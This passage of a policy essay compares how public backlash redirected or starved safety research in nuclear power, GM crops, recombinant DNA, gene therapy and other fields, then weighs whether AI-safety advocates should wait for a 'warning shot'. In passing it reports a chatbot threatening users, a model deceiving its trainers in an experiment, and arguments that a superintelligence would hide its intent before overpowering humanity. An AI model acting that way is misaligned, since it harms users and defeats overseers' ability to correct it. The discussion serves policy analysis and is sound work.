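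The licensing rules had a similar effect on reactor developers, who had to spend money arguing that a requirement written for water-cooled reactors did not apply to them. Under Part 53 they have more reason to spend it on showing how their designs fail. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under Trump's order. The rule should make such tests more valuable, provided the NRC still checks whether the demonstration reactor resembles the commercial plant.

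The children's privacy law gives companies a reason not to find out which of their users are children. A general-audience website becomes responsible for a child's data when it actually knows the child is under 13. Most social media companies therefore ban younger children and ask users for a birth date, which a ten-year-old can easily make up. If a company ran a study to count its ten-year-old users, it would know about them and become responsible for their data. Outside researchers can ask parents for consent, but they can't see the children's accounts.

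### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause sets a date when a rule expires unless somebody renews it. This reverses the voting problem, because in the parliament of 100, the 25 members who like the rule would have to win over others before the deadline, and could probably do so only by offering changes. A review clause is weaker because it only requires officials to examine the rule by a certain date, and they can publish a report and leave the rule unchanged.

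The NRC recently adopted sunset clauses under another of Trump's orders. *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*, by Morgan Lewis, a law firm with nuclear clients, explains that a list of existing rules will expire on 8 January 2027. Certain future rules will expire within five years of taking effect. The clauses are conditional, so the agency can extend a rule it wants to keep.

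So far this has mostly removed unused rules, including a hearing procedure last used in the 1970s, two that nobody has ever used, and rules for a type of drug-testing laboratory that plants no longer run. The NRC decided that most of its regulations fall outside the order because they belong to licensing systems required by law, so ALARA and the reactor licensing rules are changing through ordinary rulemaking.

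In 2009, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule requiring designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large aircraft hit the plant, a crash that had seemed possible since the attacks of September 2001. The NRC later tried to put an expiry date on the rule. After significant objections, it withdrew the expiry date and left the matter for a separate decision.

The objectors had a point, because rules about rare disasters are badly suited to automatic expiry. Seventeen years without an aircraft hitting a reactor is almost no evidence of whether the rule is useful. A hostile or understaffed agency could also let a protection lapse without having to defend the decision. A longer period before expiry would help, as would requiring agencies to publish the evidence before the deadline.

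An expiry date helps research mainly because people know in advance when evidence will matter. If the 2001 directive had required the EU to reconsider its list of exempt techniques every ten years, reviews would have fallen in 2011 and 2021. The first would have come a year too early to consider CRISPR. But laboratories would have had nine years to prepare for the second, and a good reason to compare edited plants with those produced using radiation, because the EU would have had to consider the results.

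## What separates research that was redirected from research that was starved

Advance notice of a review helps a laboratory only if it can pay its staff and obtain the plants. After each backlash, some lines of safety research kept what they needed and others lost it, often within the same technology. Five differences might explain this: whether the money came from outside the industry, whether the product stayed in use, whether researchers had access to data or test objects, whether a method was ready before the event, and whether people blamed one firm or the whole technology.

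The table splits the four technologies into seven lines of research. The entries are judgments, and several are debatable.

| Line of research | Outcome | Independent funder | Product in use | Access | Method ready | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents, just after 1979 | Redirected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Industry and regulator |
| Human error in reactors, mid-1980s | Starved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Industry and regulator |
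| GM food, feeding studies | Redirected | Yes | Yes, as imports | Mostly | Yes | Whole technology |
| GM crops outdoors | Starved | Seldom | Hardly | Little | Yes | Whole technology |
| Social media, outside studies | Starved | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes | Mostly one firm |
| Autonomous vehicles, other companies | Redirected | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | One firm |
| Autonomous vehicles, Cruise | Starved | No | No | No | Yes | One firm |

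Independent funding doesn't explain why some research was redirected and other research was starved. Car companies paid for their own safety work and it continued, while foundations offered money for social media research but couldn't buy the data. Who pays probably has more effect on whether anyone outside the company sees an unfavourable result.

Having a ready method doesn't distinguish redirected research from starved research either, since nearly every line of research had one. The methods available help explain which questions researchers took up after an accident, as with risk assessment and safety cases. But ecologists already knew how to run field trials when European trials collapsed.

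Concentrated blame helped safety research on self-driving cars but not on social media. After people blamed Uber and Cruise, their rivals still had cars to test, but no rival of Facebook had a copy of what Facebook's users had seen.

Continued use of the technology distinguishes the two groups better, though not perfectly. All three redirected lines of research concerned something people still used, including the GM soya and maize that Europe kept importing. But people also kept using Facebook and nuclear electricity while research on both was starved.

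Whether researchers had access to what they needed to study matches the outcome in six of the seven lines of research. The exception is research on human error in reactors, which the NRC hardly funded even though the plants and their operators were still there. Access therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations are consistent with this, because outdoor research did well in the middle of the moratorium once the government had found farmers willing to lend their fields.

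This fit is partly circular, however, because losing data or test objects is part of what "starved" means. A more informative question is who could withdraw the access and what they would have lost by doing so. Facebook could reduce its legal risk by closing its data. Local opponents could stop a field trial without being harmed by the missing results. The same reasoning extends to money, since the NRC could cut research contracts more easily than its own staff. On this account, research is in danger when somebody who doesn't need its results controls something the research can't replace. This explanation covers all seven lines of research, but it is looser and was devised after the outcomes were known.

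Even a match on six of the seven lines is weaker evidence than it seems. If all five causes were irrelevant, and each had an even chance of agreeing with each outcome, the chance that at least one would match six or more lines would be about 28 percent. The explanation needs testing on cases that weren't used to form it.

### Recombinant DNA, where the alarm came first

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object that the work might put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that step. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025)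 traces the fear and excitement about gene cloning to experiments by two of Berg's graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow.

In July 1974, although nobody had been hurt, Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed this moratorium, though many protested.

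About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter containment for those that seemed more dangerous. They had very little evidence for ranking the dangers, and the experiments they feared most were often the ones that could have provided that evidence. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped start the moratorium but now wanted it lifted without such detailed restrictions.

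The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Researchers also had to use bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, such as strains that needed a nutrient scarce in nature. The guidelines bound only scientists with federal funding, but most companies chose to follow them.

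Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, later wrote in a memoir that the Asilomar rules had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Public opposition added to the difficulty. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, who heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research with a few extra restrictions. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house.

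Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led the most direct test of the danger. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into a weakened form of *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain. Then they gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection and checked the mice for infection. The work needed a P4 laboratory, which few places had, and a local resident sued to stop it. *Science* published the results in March 1979. The mice that swallowed the bacteria did not catch the virus. Some preparations of the recombinant DNA infected mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself.

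The historian Susan Wright argued that scientists had designed the test for political effect. Grist quotes a meeting transcript in which one participant conceded that known pathogens made more scientific sense but would take them "politically in the wrong direction". Some of the test animals also developed tumours. Wright's criticism is fair for other bacteria, since testing a weakened K-12 strain could reveal little about them. But about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so for most laboratories it was the right strain to test.

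The rules had begun to loosen before those results appeared. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. In December 1978 the NIH lowered many containment levels and added a procedure for further changes, which the 1976 guidelines had lacked. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the steps that followed: weaker containment for many K-12 experiments in January 1980, an exemption for K-12 research in July 1981 and a simpler set of guidelines in April 1982. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

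LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on that committee, estimates that the episode delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. Funding data also suggest that the field recovered quickly. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Government Funding of Basic and Applied Research* shows that NIH projects involving genetic manipulation rose from 546 in 1978, worth $61 million, to 1,588 in 1982, worth $185 million, which roughly doubled spending after inflation. These figures cover all research that used the technique, and very little of it was about safety. Even in 1985, the GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that only a small number of biotechnology projects directly assessed risk.

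Access explains this case fairly well. Experiments on the risks went slowly while few laboratories could legally do them. No company could withhold the bacteria, because any well-equipped laboratory could make its own. The NIH controlled the rules and wanted to know the risks, because the rules were delaying research it paid for. Continued use can't explain this case, because there was no product in 1975. The opposition may not have been a backlash at all, since it was intense in a few university towns but it is unclear how many other Americans shared it.

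### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, usually carried by a modified virus called a vector. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The vector was an adenovirus, a type that can cause colds. *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects* reports that he received the highest of six doses, had a severe immune reaction within 24 hours and died of multiple organ failure four days after the treatment. Another patient survived the same dose. According to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, researchers considered such vectors reasonably safe, although two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests.

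In January 2000 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American drug trials, stopped all gene therapy trials at the Pennsylvania institute after finding that its researchers had broken the study's rules. The NIH also asked researchers elsewhere about their adenovirus trials. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had properly reported at the time. The NIH could demand this information because it funded much of the research. The scandal brought safety data into the open, whereas Cambridge Analytica gave Facebook a reason to close access to its data.

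Many researchers turned to existing vectors. *Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases* notes that by about 1996 other groups had delivered genes to the retina with lentiviruses, which are related to HIV, and with adeno-associated virus (AAV), which provokes a milder immune response than adenovirus. A settlement with the government barred James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania institute, from leading human trials until 2010. But his laboratory could still work on the question his treatment had raised. It continued its animal research and found new types of AAV that are now widely used.

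The next harm came from a retrovirus, a virus that inserts its genes into the patient's own DNA. Doctors in Paris and London used one to treat boys born without a working immune system. The treatment restored immunity in most of them, but five of 20 developed leukaemia within two to six years, and one died. The inserted DNA had landed near a gene called *LMO2*, which can cause cancer when switched on. In January 2003, after the second case, the FDA halted trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. It eased the halt that April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics*.

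Researchers responded by removing the part of the vector that switched on neighbouring genes. A trial of the altered retrovirus, published in 2014, reported no leukaemia among nine boys followed for about one to three years. That was encouraging but not conclusive, because some of the earlier cases had taken longer than three years to appear, and even if the risk had still been one in four, all nine boys would have escaped leukaemia about 8 percent of the time. The researchers also found fewer insertions near cancer genes, which is better evidence that the change worked. *A Look to Future Directions in Gene Therapy Research for Monogenic Diseases*, a 2006 review, based its research agenda on the harm in earlier trials, which is a clear sign of redirection.

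Funding is harder to trace. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* describes a sharp fall in grants for basic research, animal studies and vector production. But Ledley, McNamee and colleagues (2013), in *Why commercialization of gene therapy stalled*, conclude that the field had matured steadily since the 1980s, with more than 35,000 papers and 1,800 trials. Both may be right, because cumulative totals can only rise and can easily hide a few bad years for one kind of grant.

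Trial counts give a partial check on whether gene therapy research was redirected or starved. Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017), in *Gene therapies development*, found peaks of 117 new trials in 1999 and 120 in 2008, a drop between 2009 and 2012, and a rise to 163 in 2015. They attribute the drops to reports of adverse events. That explanation is plausible after 1999 but less so after 2008, because the best-known leukaemia cases were already public and a financial crisis had just begun. The move to other vectors was also slower than it looks in hindsight. Adenovirus carried the gene in 22 percent of all trials up to 2015, and AAV in under 7 percent, though these totals include the early years and adenovirus remained useful against cancer.

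Gene therapy recovered at about the time it produced an approved treatment. The European Union approved Glybera, an AAV treatment for a rare metabolic disease, in 2012, and investors returned at around the same time. *Gene Therapy for Genetic Syndromes* counts 397 trials started in 2022, but that count comes from a different database and can't be compared directly with the earlier figures. The newer vectors have since harmed patients too. Several boys died after high doses of AAV in a trial for a muscle disease, and some children treated with a lentivirus for a brain disease developed blood cancers.

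Gene therapy supports the weaker claim about access. The general halt on retroviruses in blood stem cells lasted about three months, and laboratories kept their animals and vectors throughout, so work on safer vectors could continue. If grants for animal studies did fall sharply, the case resembles research on human error in reactors, where researchers kept their access but lost funding. Again, continued use can't be the explanation, because Europe and the United States had no approved gene therapy in 1999.

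### Weak points in the comparison

Both tests were rather easy for the access explanation to pass. Biologists can usually make their own test objects, so no company could shut them out. A harder test would need a technology that only its maker can study, and a maker that stayed open after a scandal. The vehicle companies come closest, but they were mostly studying their own cars.

All six technologies are also famous. If a backlash ended a small research field in the 1960s and nobody wrote its history, that field would not appear here, though it might have had excellent access to data. The cases also span half a century and several legal systems. An American agency in 1979 could reassign its own research money within months, while a European regulator in 2025 needed a portal, a procedure and the cooperation of other countries. Some of the apparent effect of access may therefore come from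 having one agency in charge.

Whoever fills in such a table knows which research succeeded, and can easily record "mostly" for access where it did and "little access" where it failed. GM feeding studies got a "mostly" even though companies refused to supply seeds to some laboratories. A stricter reader could lower that rating, and access would then fit only five of the seven lines, the same number as continued use.

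### Whether the backlash made any difference

The best argument against the idea that backlashes shaped this research is economic. Research follows expected sales, and in most of these cases sales prospects had changed for other reasons. American companies had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. Twitter closed its data when it needed revenue. Biotechnology shares crashed in the spring of 2000, six months after Gelsinger's death. *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?* describes a "hype cycle" in which investors expected quick cures and lost interest when none arrived. On this view, research budgets would have been much the same without the public anger.

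This argument is hard to refute when applied to total spending. Most of the growth in American reactor research came before the accident, and annual trial counts can't separate the effect of Gelsinger's death from that of the stock market crash. Monoclonal antibodies, another new kind of drug, depended on many of the same investors and kept advancing, but they were a more mature technology, so the comparison proves little.

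The economic argument is weaker where the backlash itself changed the market. European seed companies gave up field trials largely because public opposition and the moratorium had ended their hopes of selling the crops.

Economics also can't explain why researchers chose the questions they did, since a falling share price gives nobody a reason to study *LMO2*. But the accidents could explain those choices without the public backlash. Researchers would have studied that gene after the leukaemia cases even if no newspaper had reported them, and engineers would have wanted to understand small leaks at Three Mile Island in any case. In nuclear power and gene therapy, new knowledge and public anger arrived together, and the evidence doesn't let us cleanly separate their effects.

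GM crops are the best case for studying the effect of public opinion alone, because there had been no accident to learn from. European researchers still lost most of their field trials, and the EU funded feeding studies partly to answer public fears. Recombinant DNA research had no accident either, but scientists' own caution had produced the moratorium and the Asilomar rules before most of the public had heard of the subject. Public opposition had a smaller, mostly local effect there, such as the halt in Cambridge, which ended once the residents on the board had heard the evidence.

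## Advocating for alignment research before an incident

GM crops and recombinant DNA were both restricted before anybody had been hurt. Advocates of alignment research disagree about whether that could happen with AI, or whether politicians will act only after a *warning shot*, an AI incident that does limited harm and shows that much greater harm is possible. Advocates might do better to save their effort until an incident happens if politicians need one, but if waiting is a mistake, they have to persuade people with existing evidence.

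### Why some advocates expect politics to wait

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a 2026 post, argues that "without a warning shot, humans tend not to act." Its author ignored the known risks of a bad diet until a blood test made them feel real. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI may eventually warrant much stronger regulation, but he first wants stronger evidence of imminent danger and enough detail about it to write sensible rules.

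The most commonly cited precedent is Three Mile Island, after which support for building new American reactors fell from about 60 percent to 45, though individual polls varied considerably. Most of the table's figures come from Walker. The Harris result on local plants comes from Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls.

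| Question | Before the accident | April 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Build more plants? (New York Times–CBS) | 69% for, 21% against (July 1977) | 46% for, 41% against |
| Build more plants? (Harris) | 57% for (October 1978) | 52% for, 42% against |
| Build one in your community? | 55% for, 33% against (New York Times–CBS, July 1977); 35% for, 56% against (Harris, October 1978) | 38% for, 56% against (New York Times–CBS) |

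The size of the drop depends on the starting date. Support for a local plant fell by 17 points measured from 1977, but rose by 3 measured from six months before the accident. Two different firms ran the earlier polls, so a difference of a few points may not be meaningful. But Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, also finds that a majority opposed local plants before the accident.

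Some of the national drop soon reversed. In Harris polls, supporters of new plants led opponents by 26 points in October 1978 and by only one point shortly after the accident. By August their lead was back to 19 points. Opponents briefly moved ahead when Kemeny's commission reported that autumn, but by January 1980 supporters led by 12. Rosa dates firm majority opposition to the much worse Chernobyl accident of 1986. That majority did not last either. Gallup (2019) found Americans evenly split on nuclear energy, and *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) reports 72 percent in favour. Bisconti's firm polls for the nuclear industry and words its question differently, but opposition has clearly fallen since Chernobyl. An accident can shift opinion within days, and advocates may have only a few months before much of that shift reverses.

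The polls also show that the public's wishes were vague. Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 21 to 26 percent objected to further licences if the government required better safety standards. Many people evidently objected to neither policy, so whoever chose which one to propose had considerable influence over the result.

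### Why others think waiting would fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against waiting for an incident in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect no warning from superintelligence, AI more capable than any human, because a system able to defeat humanity would have no reason to make a clumsy attempt first. Any AI disaster that people survive would therefore probably involve a much weaker system, and the industry could treat the disaster as a reason for more AI. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a germ, companies might ask for freedom to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the chatbot into helping, companies might say that a more intelligent one would have noticed.

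Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as an example of a wasted warning. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks and about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. A leak might have caused the pandemic, yet such experiments continued around the world afterward with few new limits. This is good evidence that attention alone is not enough to bring new limits, but weaker evidence that people ignore clear warnings, because scientists still dispute where the virus came from.

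Their other example is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 2001. Iraq's government had little to do with them, but some American officials already wanted to topple it and used the attacks as an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians who had prepared could use a small AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, though this precedent is uncomfortable for anyone who wants the response to fit the cause.

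Some campaigners think there is no need to wait for a disaster. They argue that lesser events, such as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, may draw enough attention, and that politicians will take AI seriously once they realise it could kill them too. They point out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. But those governments responded by trying to build the bomb first, so the example fits Yudkowsky and Soares's fears better than it fits the campaigners' argument.

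### Eight conditions for a useful warning shot

A 2026 framework by people who want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence lists eight conditions an event must meet to produce an effective response. One of their test cases is a cyberattack that uses AI to disrupt infrastructure such as power, water or fuel. The last column summarizes their discussion of it.

| Condition | What it requires | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
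|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible on current knowledge | Yes |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | Probably |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | People experience a single clear moment | Doubtful |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people it has to persuade | Doubtful |
| Attributed | People believe that AI caused it | Probably |
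| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful |
| Response available | A worked-out policy already has advocates | Depends on preparation |

An attack in which AI agents disrupt infrastructure is *likely*, because attackers have disrupted infrastructure without AI and AI agents have done most of the work in other intrusions. It could also come early enough to be *timely*. But companies may give defenders early access to powerful models, which would let them fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

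Two older attacks show that an event becomes *visceral* more through its effect on ordinary people than through its technical sophistication. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, was less sophisticated and reached only the company's billing systems. But the company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers across the south-eastern United States queued for petrol.

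An attack is less likely to seem *sudden* if many smaller ones come first, because people get used to them. In experiments on climate change, Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people felt more urgency when shown whether a lake froze each winter than when shown a gradual temperature curve. Years of warnings also make an attack less *unexpected*. To still surprise people, it would probably have to do exceptional damage or show an ability that they didn't think AI had.

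AI's role is easier to identify in a cyberattack than in some other disasters. When attackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which they changed their code suggested that they were using AI. A pandemic would leave fewer clues, since nobody can tell from a virus alone whether a chatbot helped to design it.

*Backlash* is the hardest condition for a cyberattack to meet. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used its Claude model, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. If a hostile state launched a cyberattack, most of the anger would go towards that state. The framework's test cases omit the last condition, an *available response*, because that condition depends more on advocates than on the event.

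If all eight conditions are necessary, success will be rare. Suppose an event has happened and each of the other seven conditions has an independent 70 percent chance of holding. All seven will hold about 8 percent of the time (0.7⁷). After ten such events, the chance that at least one has met all seven is about 58 percent. If advocates always had a response ready, it would be about 71 percent. The real figures may be lower, because people who dismiss the first few events will find the next ones easier to ignore. But the conditions are probably not all necessary. Three Mile Island led to new rules and new research even though it did very little physical harm.

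### Elmore's objection and the replies

In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) argues that an event persuades only people who are ready to see it as a warning. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI. She imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this will reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have accepted another explanation or lost interest.

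Elmore contrasts this with seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation. Elmore had studied whether machines could learn language, saw at once what the answer implied, and left another field to campaign. This also partly resolves a conflict with the framework, which calls for events to be unexpected, because people can know in advance what an event would mean and still be surprised when it happens.

A commenter on Elmore's post quotes the essayist Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot by definition does limited harm, so people can disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or a bug that engineers can easily fix. Gwern was writing about Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023 and that many people found funny.

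Polls taken after Three Mile Island partly support Elmore. Resources for the Future suggests that people interpreted the accident according to their existing views of nuclear power. Some saw that nobody had been hurt and the emergency systems had worked, while others believed luck alone had prevented a catastrophe. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points. In a poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42 percent said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it had not affected their opinion.

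Still, 42 percent is too many people for all of them to have been well prepared. An event can frighten people who know little about a technology, and misunderstanding may even have added to the fear in this case, since 36 percent of respondents in a New York Times poll believed the accident would produce an explosion with a mushroom cloud. Elmore's objection is stronger about what people do next, because frightened people with no particular policy in mind will often accept whatever officials offer.

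Several replies to Elmore accept that groundwork is necessary but defend the idea of a warning shot. Stefan Torges notes that ChatGPT prompted a burst of policymaking, though little of it lasted. Owen Cotton-Barratt says Elmore attacks a weak version of the idea and overlooks a real phenomenon. Jack_S thinks advocates who expect short windows of opportunity, unlike those who expect steady persuasion to work, should hold some proposals in reserve, build relationships before asking for anything, and avoid claims that would reduce their influence now but sound reasonable after an incident. Elmore agreed with these suggestions.

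A commenter called dsj argues that accidents are useful mainly because they give engineers a real failure to study in detail, as air crashes do. This point matters more for research. Yudkowsky and Soares also admire air-crash investigators, but they doubt that AI companies can learn in the same way. They say that when a model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Both views fit the history of nuclear power, where engineers learned a great deal from a damaged reactor because they already knew how to analyse one. Researchers will learn much less from an AI incident if nobody has kept the evidence or developed methods for examining it.

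### Does preparation work?

Preparing for an incident is a middle position between waiting for one and trying to win the argument without one. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (gabsherm) argues that proposals and relationships from before a crisis largely determine the laws that follow it. The essay's most encouraging example is the SolarWinds hack. In December 2020, Americans learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which many government agencies used. Nine months earlier, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020), led by a senator and a congressman, had published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity. Its report opened with a short story in which a Senate employee looks out over a Washington ruined by a cyberattack.

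Congress adopted many of the proposals, but the hack deserves less credit than this account suggests. The best-known proposal created a National Cyber Director in the White House. The U.S. Senate had already held a hearing on it while working on the annual defence bill, and both houses passed that bill days before the hack became public. A law of March 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks fits the account better. The commission had proposed such a requirement, as the Heritage Foundation's *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement* points out. But the law came 15 months after the hack became public, and the Colonial Pipeline attack had happened in between.

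In 2024, Ma and Montgomery's *Annual Assessments* counted 48 percent of the recommendations as fully implemented, and about 80 percent when those nearing implementation were included. Gabsherm's statement that the government implemented roughly 80 percent in five years combines the two categories. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* found that the fully implemented share had fallen to 35 percent, from about 39 of the 82 recommendations to about 29. CyberScoop reports that this was the first of five annual reviews to find the country going backwards, and that the reviewers wanted the Trump administration to reverse its cuts to cyber staff and budgets. Preparation helped get the policies adopted but couldn't protect them from a later government, much as the NRC's research money did not survive the 1980s.

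Advocates of alignment research would also find the commission hard to copy, because members of Congress led it and could put its proposals into bills themselves. In all of gabsherm's examples, the successful plans came from people inside government or close to it.

The response to the September 2001 attacks shows the danger in this. Officials had wanted wider surveillance powers for some time, and Congress granted many of them in the PATRIOT Act within seven weeks. The National Security Agency later relied on one section of the act to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. In 2014 a federal privacy board found no case in which this programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. Congress had set 16 of the act's provisions to expire, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

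AI companies can have proposals ready too, and gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, companies might well be the first to propose more spending on AI-powered defence. Some of that spending could be useful, but it would do little to explain why AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them.

### *The China Syndrome*

*The China Syndrome* is a thriller about a television reporter who witnesses a near-accident at a nuclear plant and an engineer who discovers that its builders cut corners. It opened in more than 600 American cinemas on 16 March 1979, twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island. Krämer's *The Politics of Independence* traces the project to 1973 or 1974, when the filmmaker Mike Gray began work on a thriller meant to bring left-wing politics to a wide audience. The studio later merged it with Jane Fonda's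 plan for a film about Karen Silkwood, a plutonium worker who died in a car crash on the way to meet a reporter. The film was a success even before the accident. Fonda and her husband, the politician Tom Hayden, then toured the country speaking at anti-nuclear rallies. Their wider aim was public control of large corporations.

Walker writes that the accident magnified the film's impact, and the film probably shaped how people understood the accident. *Time* magazine compared the plant spokesman's statements to lines from the film's script. But we can't tell from the polls how much the film contributed, because the "before" figures date from 1977 and 1978, and any change by April 1979 includes the effects of both the film and the accident.

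The film did less for safety research, even though it got an important part of the danger right. In its near-accident, a stuck gauge misleads the operators about the water level. Yet by the mid-1980s the NRC was paying for almost no research on human error. Fonda and Hayden had wanted to turn people against nuclear power and the companies behind it, and they had no reason to ask for better studies of control rooms. Advocates who want research funded need to propose it separately, because public alarm can just as easily lead to closing plants or hiring inspectors.

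### What researchers could have ready

The first thing to prepare is a method for investigating incidents. Investigators would need to know which records to save afterwards, how to rerun the model under the same conditions, and how to test whether other models share the fault. They could practise on small failures now.

They also need access to the evidence, and an agreement made after the event may come too late. AI companies may soon delete conversations unless their filters flagged them as dangerous. Filters that failed to stop somebody from misusing a model may also have failed to flag the conversation. The attacker may also have spread the work over several accounts or companies. And the company with the best evidence has the most to lose by sharing it, as was true of Facebook. Keeping every conversation would seriously threaten privacy, so a more limited duty makes sense, perhaps to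 keep logs of what AI agents do on other people's computers and to give them to an independent investigator after a specified kind of incident.

Funding terms matter because public interest will fade. The NRC's research support halved about every five and a half years after 1981. An alignment programme that began at $10 million a year and shrank at that rate would receive about $60 million over ten years, but only about $3 million in the final year. If the same $60 million were committed at the start, the programme could spend $6 million every year. A steady budget would help a laboratory plan and make it less likely to lose staff just as its slow experiments finish.

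Advocates could also ask officials to agree in advance on which events would trigger funding. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests getting people to accept beforehand that a particular event would be a tipping point. An official who thinks the event unlikely gives up little by agreeing. The definition has to be precise, though. Elmore recalls that AI safety experts had long treated evidence of a model deceiving its trainers as a reason to stop development, but when Anthropic researchers reported such behaviour in an experiment, the experts argued about whether it counted.

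*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, already proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed safely. Someone would have to work out when development could proceed safely, so a halt would make alignment research more important. But unless researchers could still experiment on advanced models, a halt could also make that research harder, just as the European moratorium made field trials harder.

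### The costs of speaking early

Advocates who warn of an incident that doesn't happen lose credibility. In a discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a commenter who shares many worries about AI warns against pretending that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) "has a good track record". Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Scher and colleagues work there.

A correct forecast can look wrong if a few years pass without an incident. Suppose the chance of a serious incident is 30 percent a year, and an advocate says so. There is a 34 percent chance (0.7³) that three years will pass without one, and many listeners will then decide that the advocate was wrong. Giving a probability instead of a vivid prediction helps a little. It probably helps more to ask for things that would be useful whether or not a serious incident happens, such as incident reports and better tests. But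 advocates who first mention a risk after an incident will look as if they are exploiting it.

Political alliances involve a similar trade-off. The anti-nuclear movement gained strength from environmentalists and from campaigners against nuclear weapons. If alignment researchers joined forces with groups worried about job losses or discrimination, they would reach more people, but conservatives might come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause. A new government could then cut the research along with its predecessor's other programs.

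The other major drawback is that early advocates may get the rules they ask for before anyone understands the problem. The Asilomar rules made it harder to measure the risks that had prompted them, and the EU wrote its definition of a GMO 22 years before CRISPR. A law that named today's tests for deceptive AI could force companies to keep running them long after researchers had found better ones. Rules that require companies to keep records and give investigators access are safer to adopt early, because they remain useful even if current ideas about how AI will fail turn out to be wrong.

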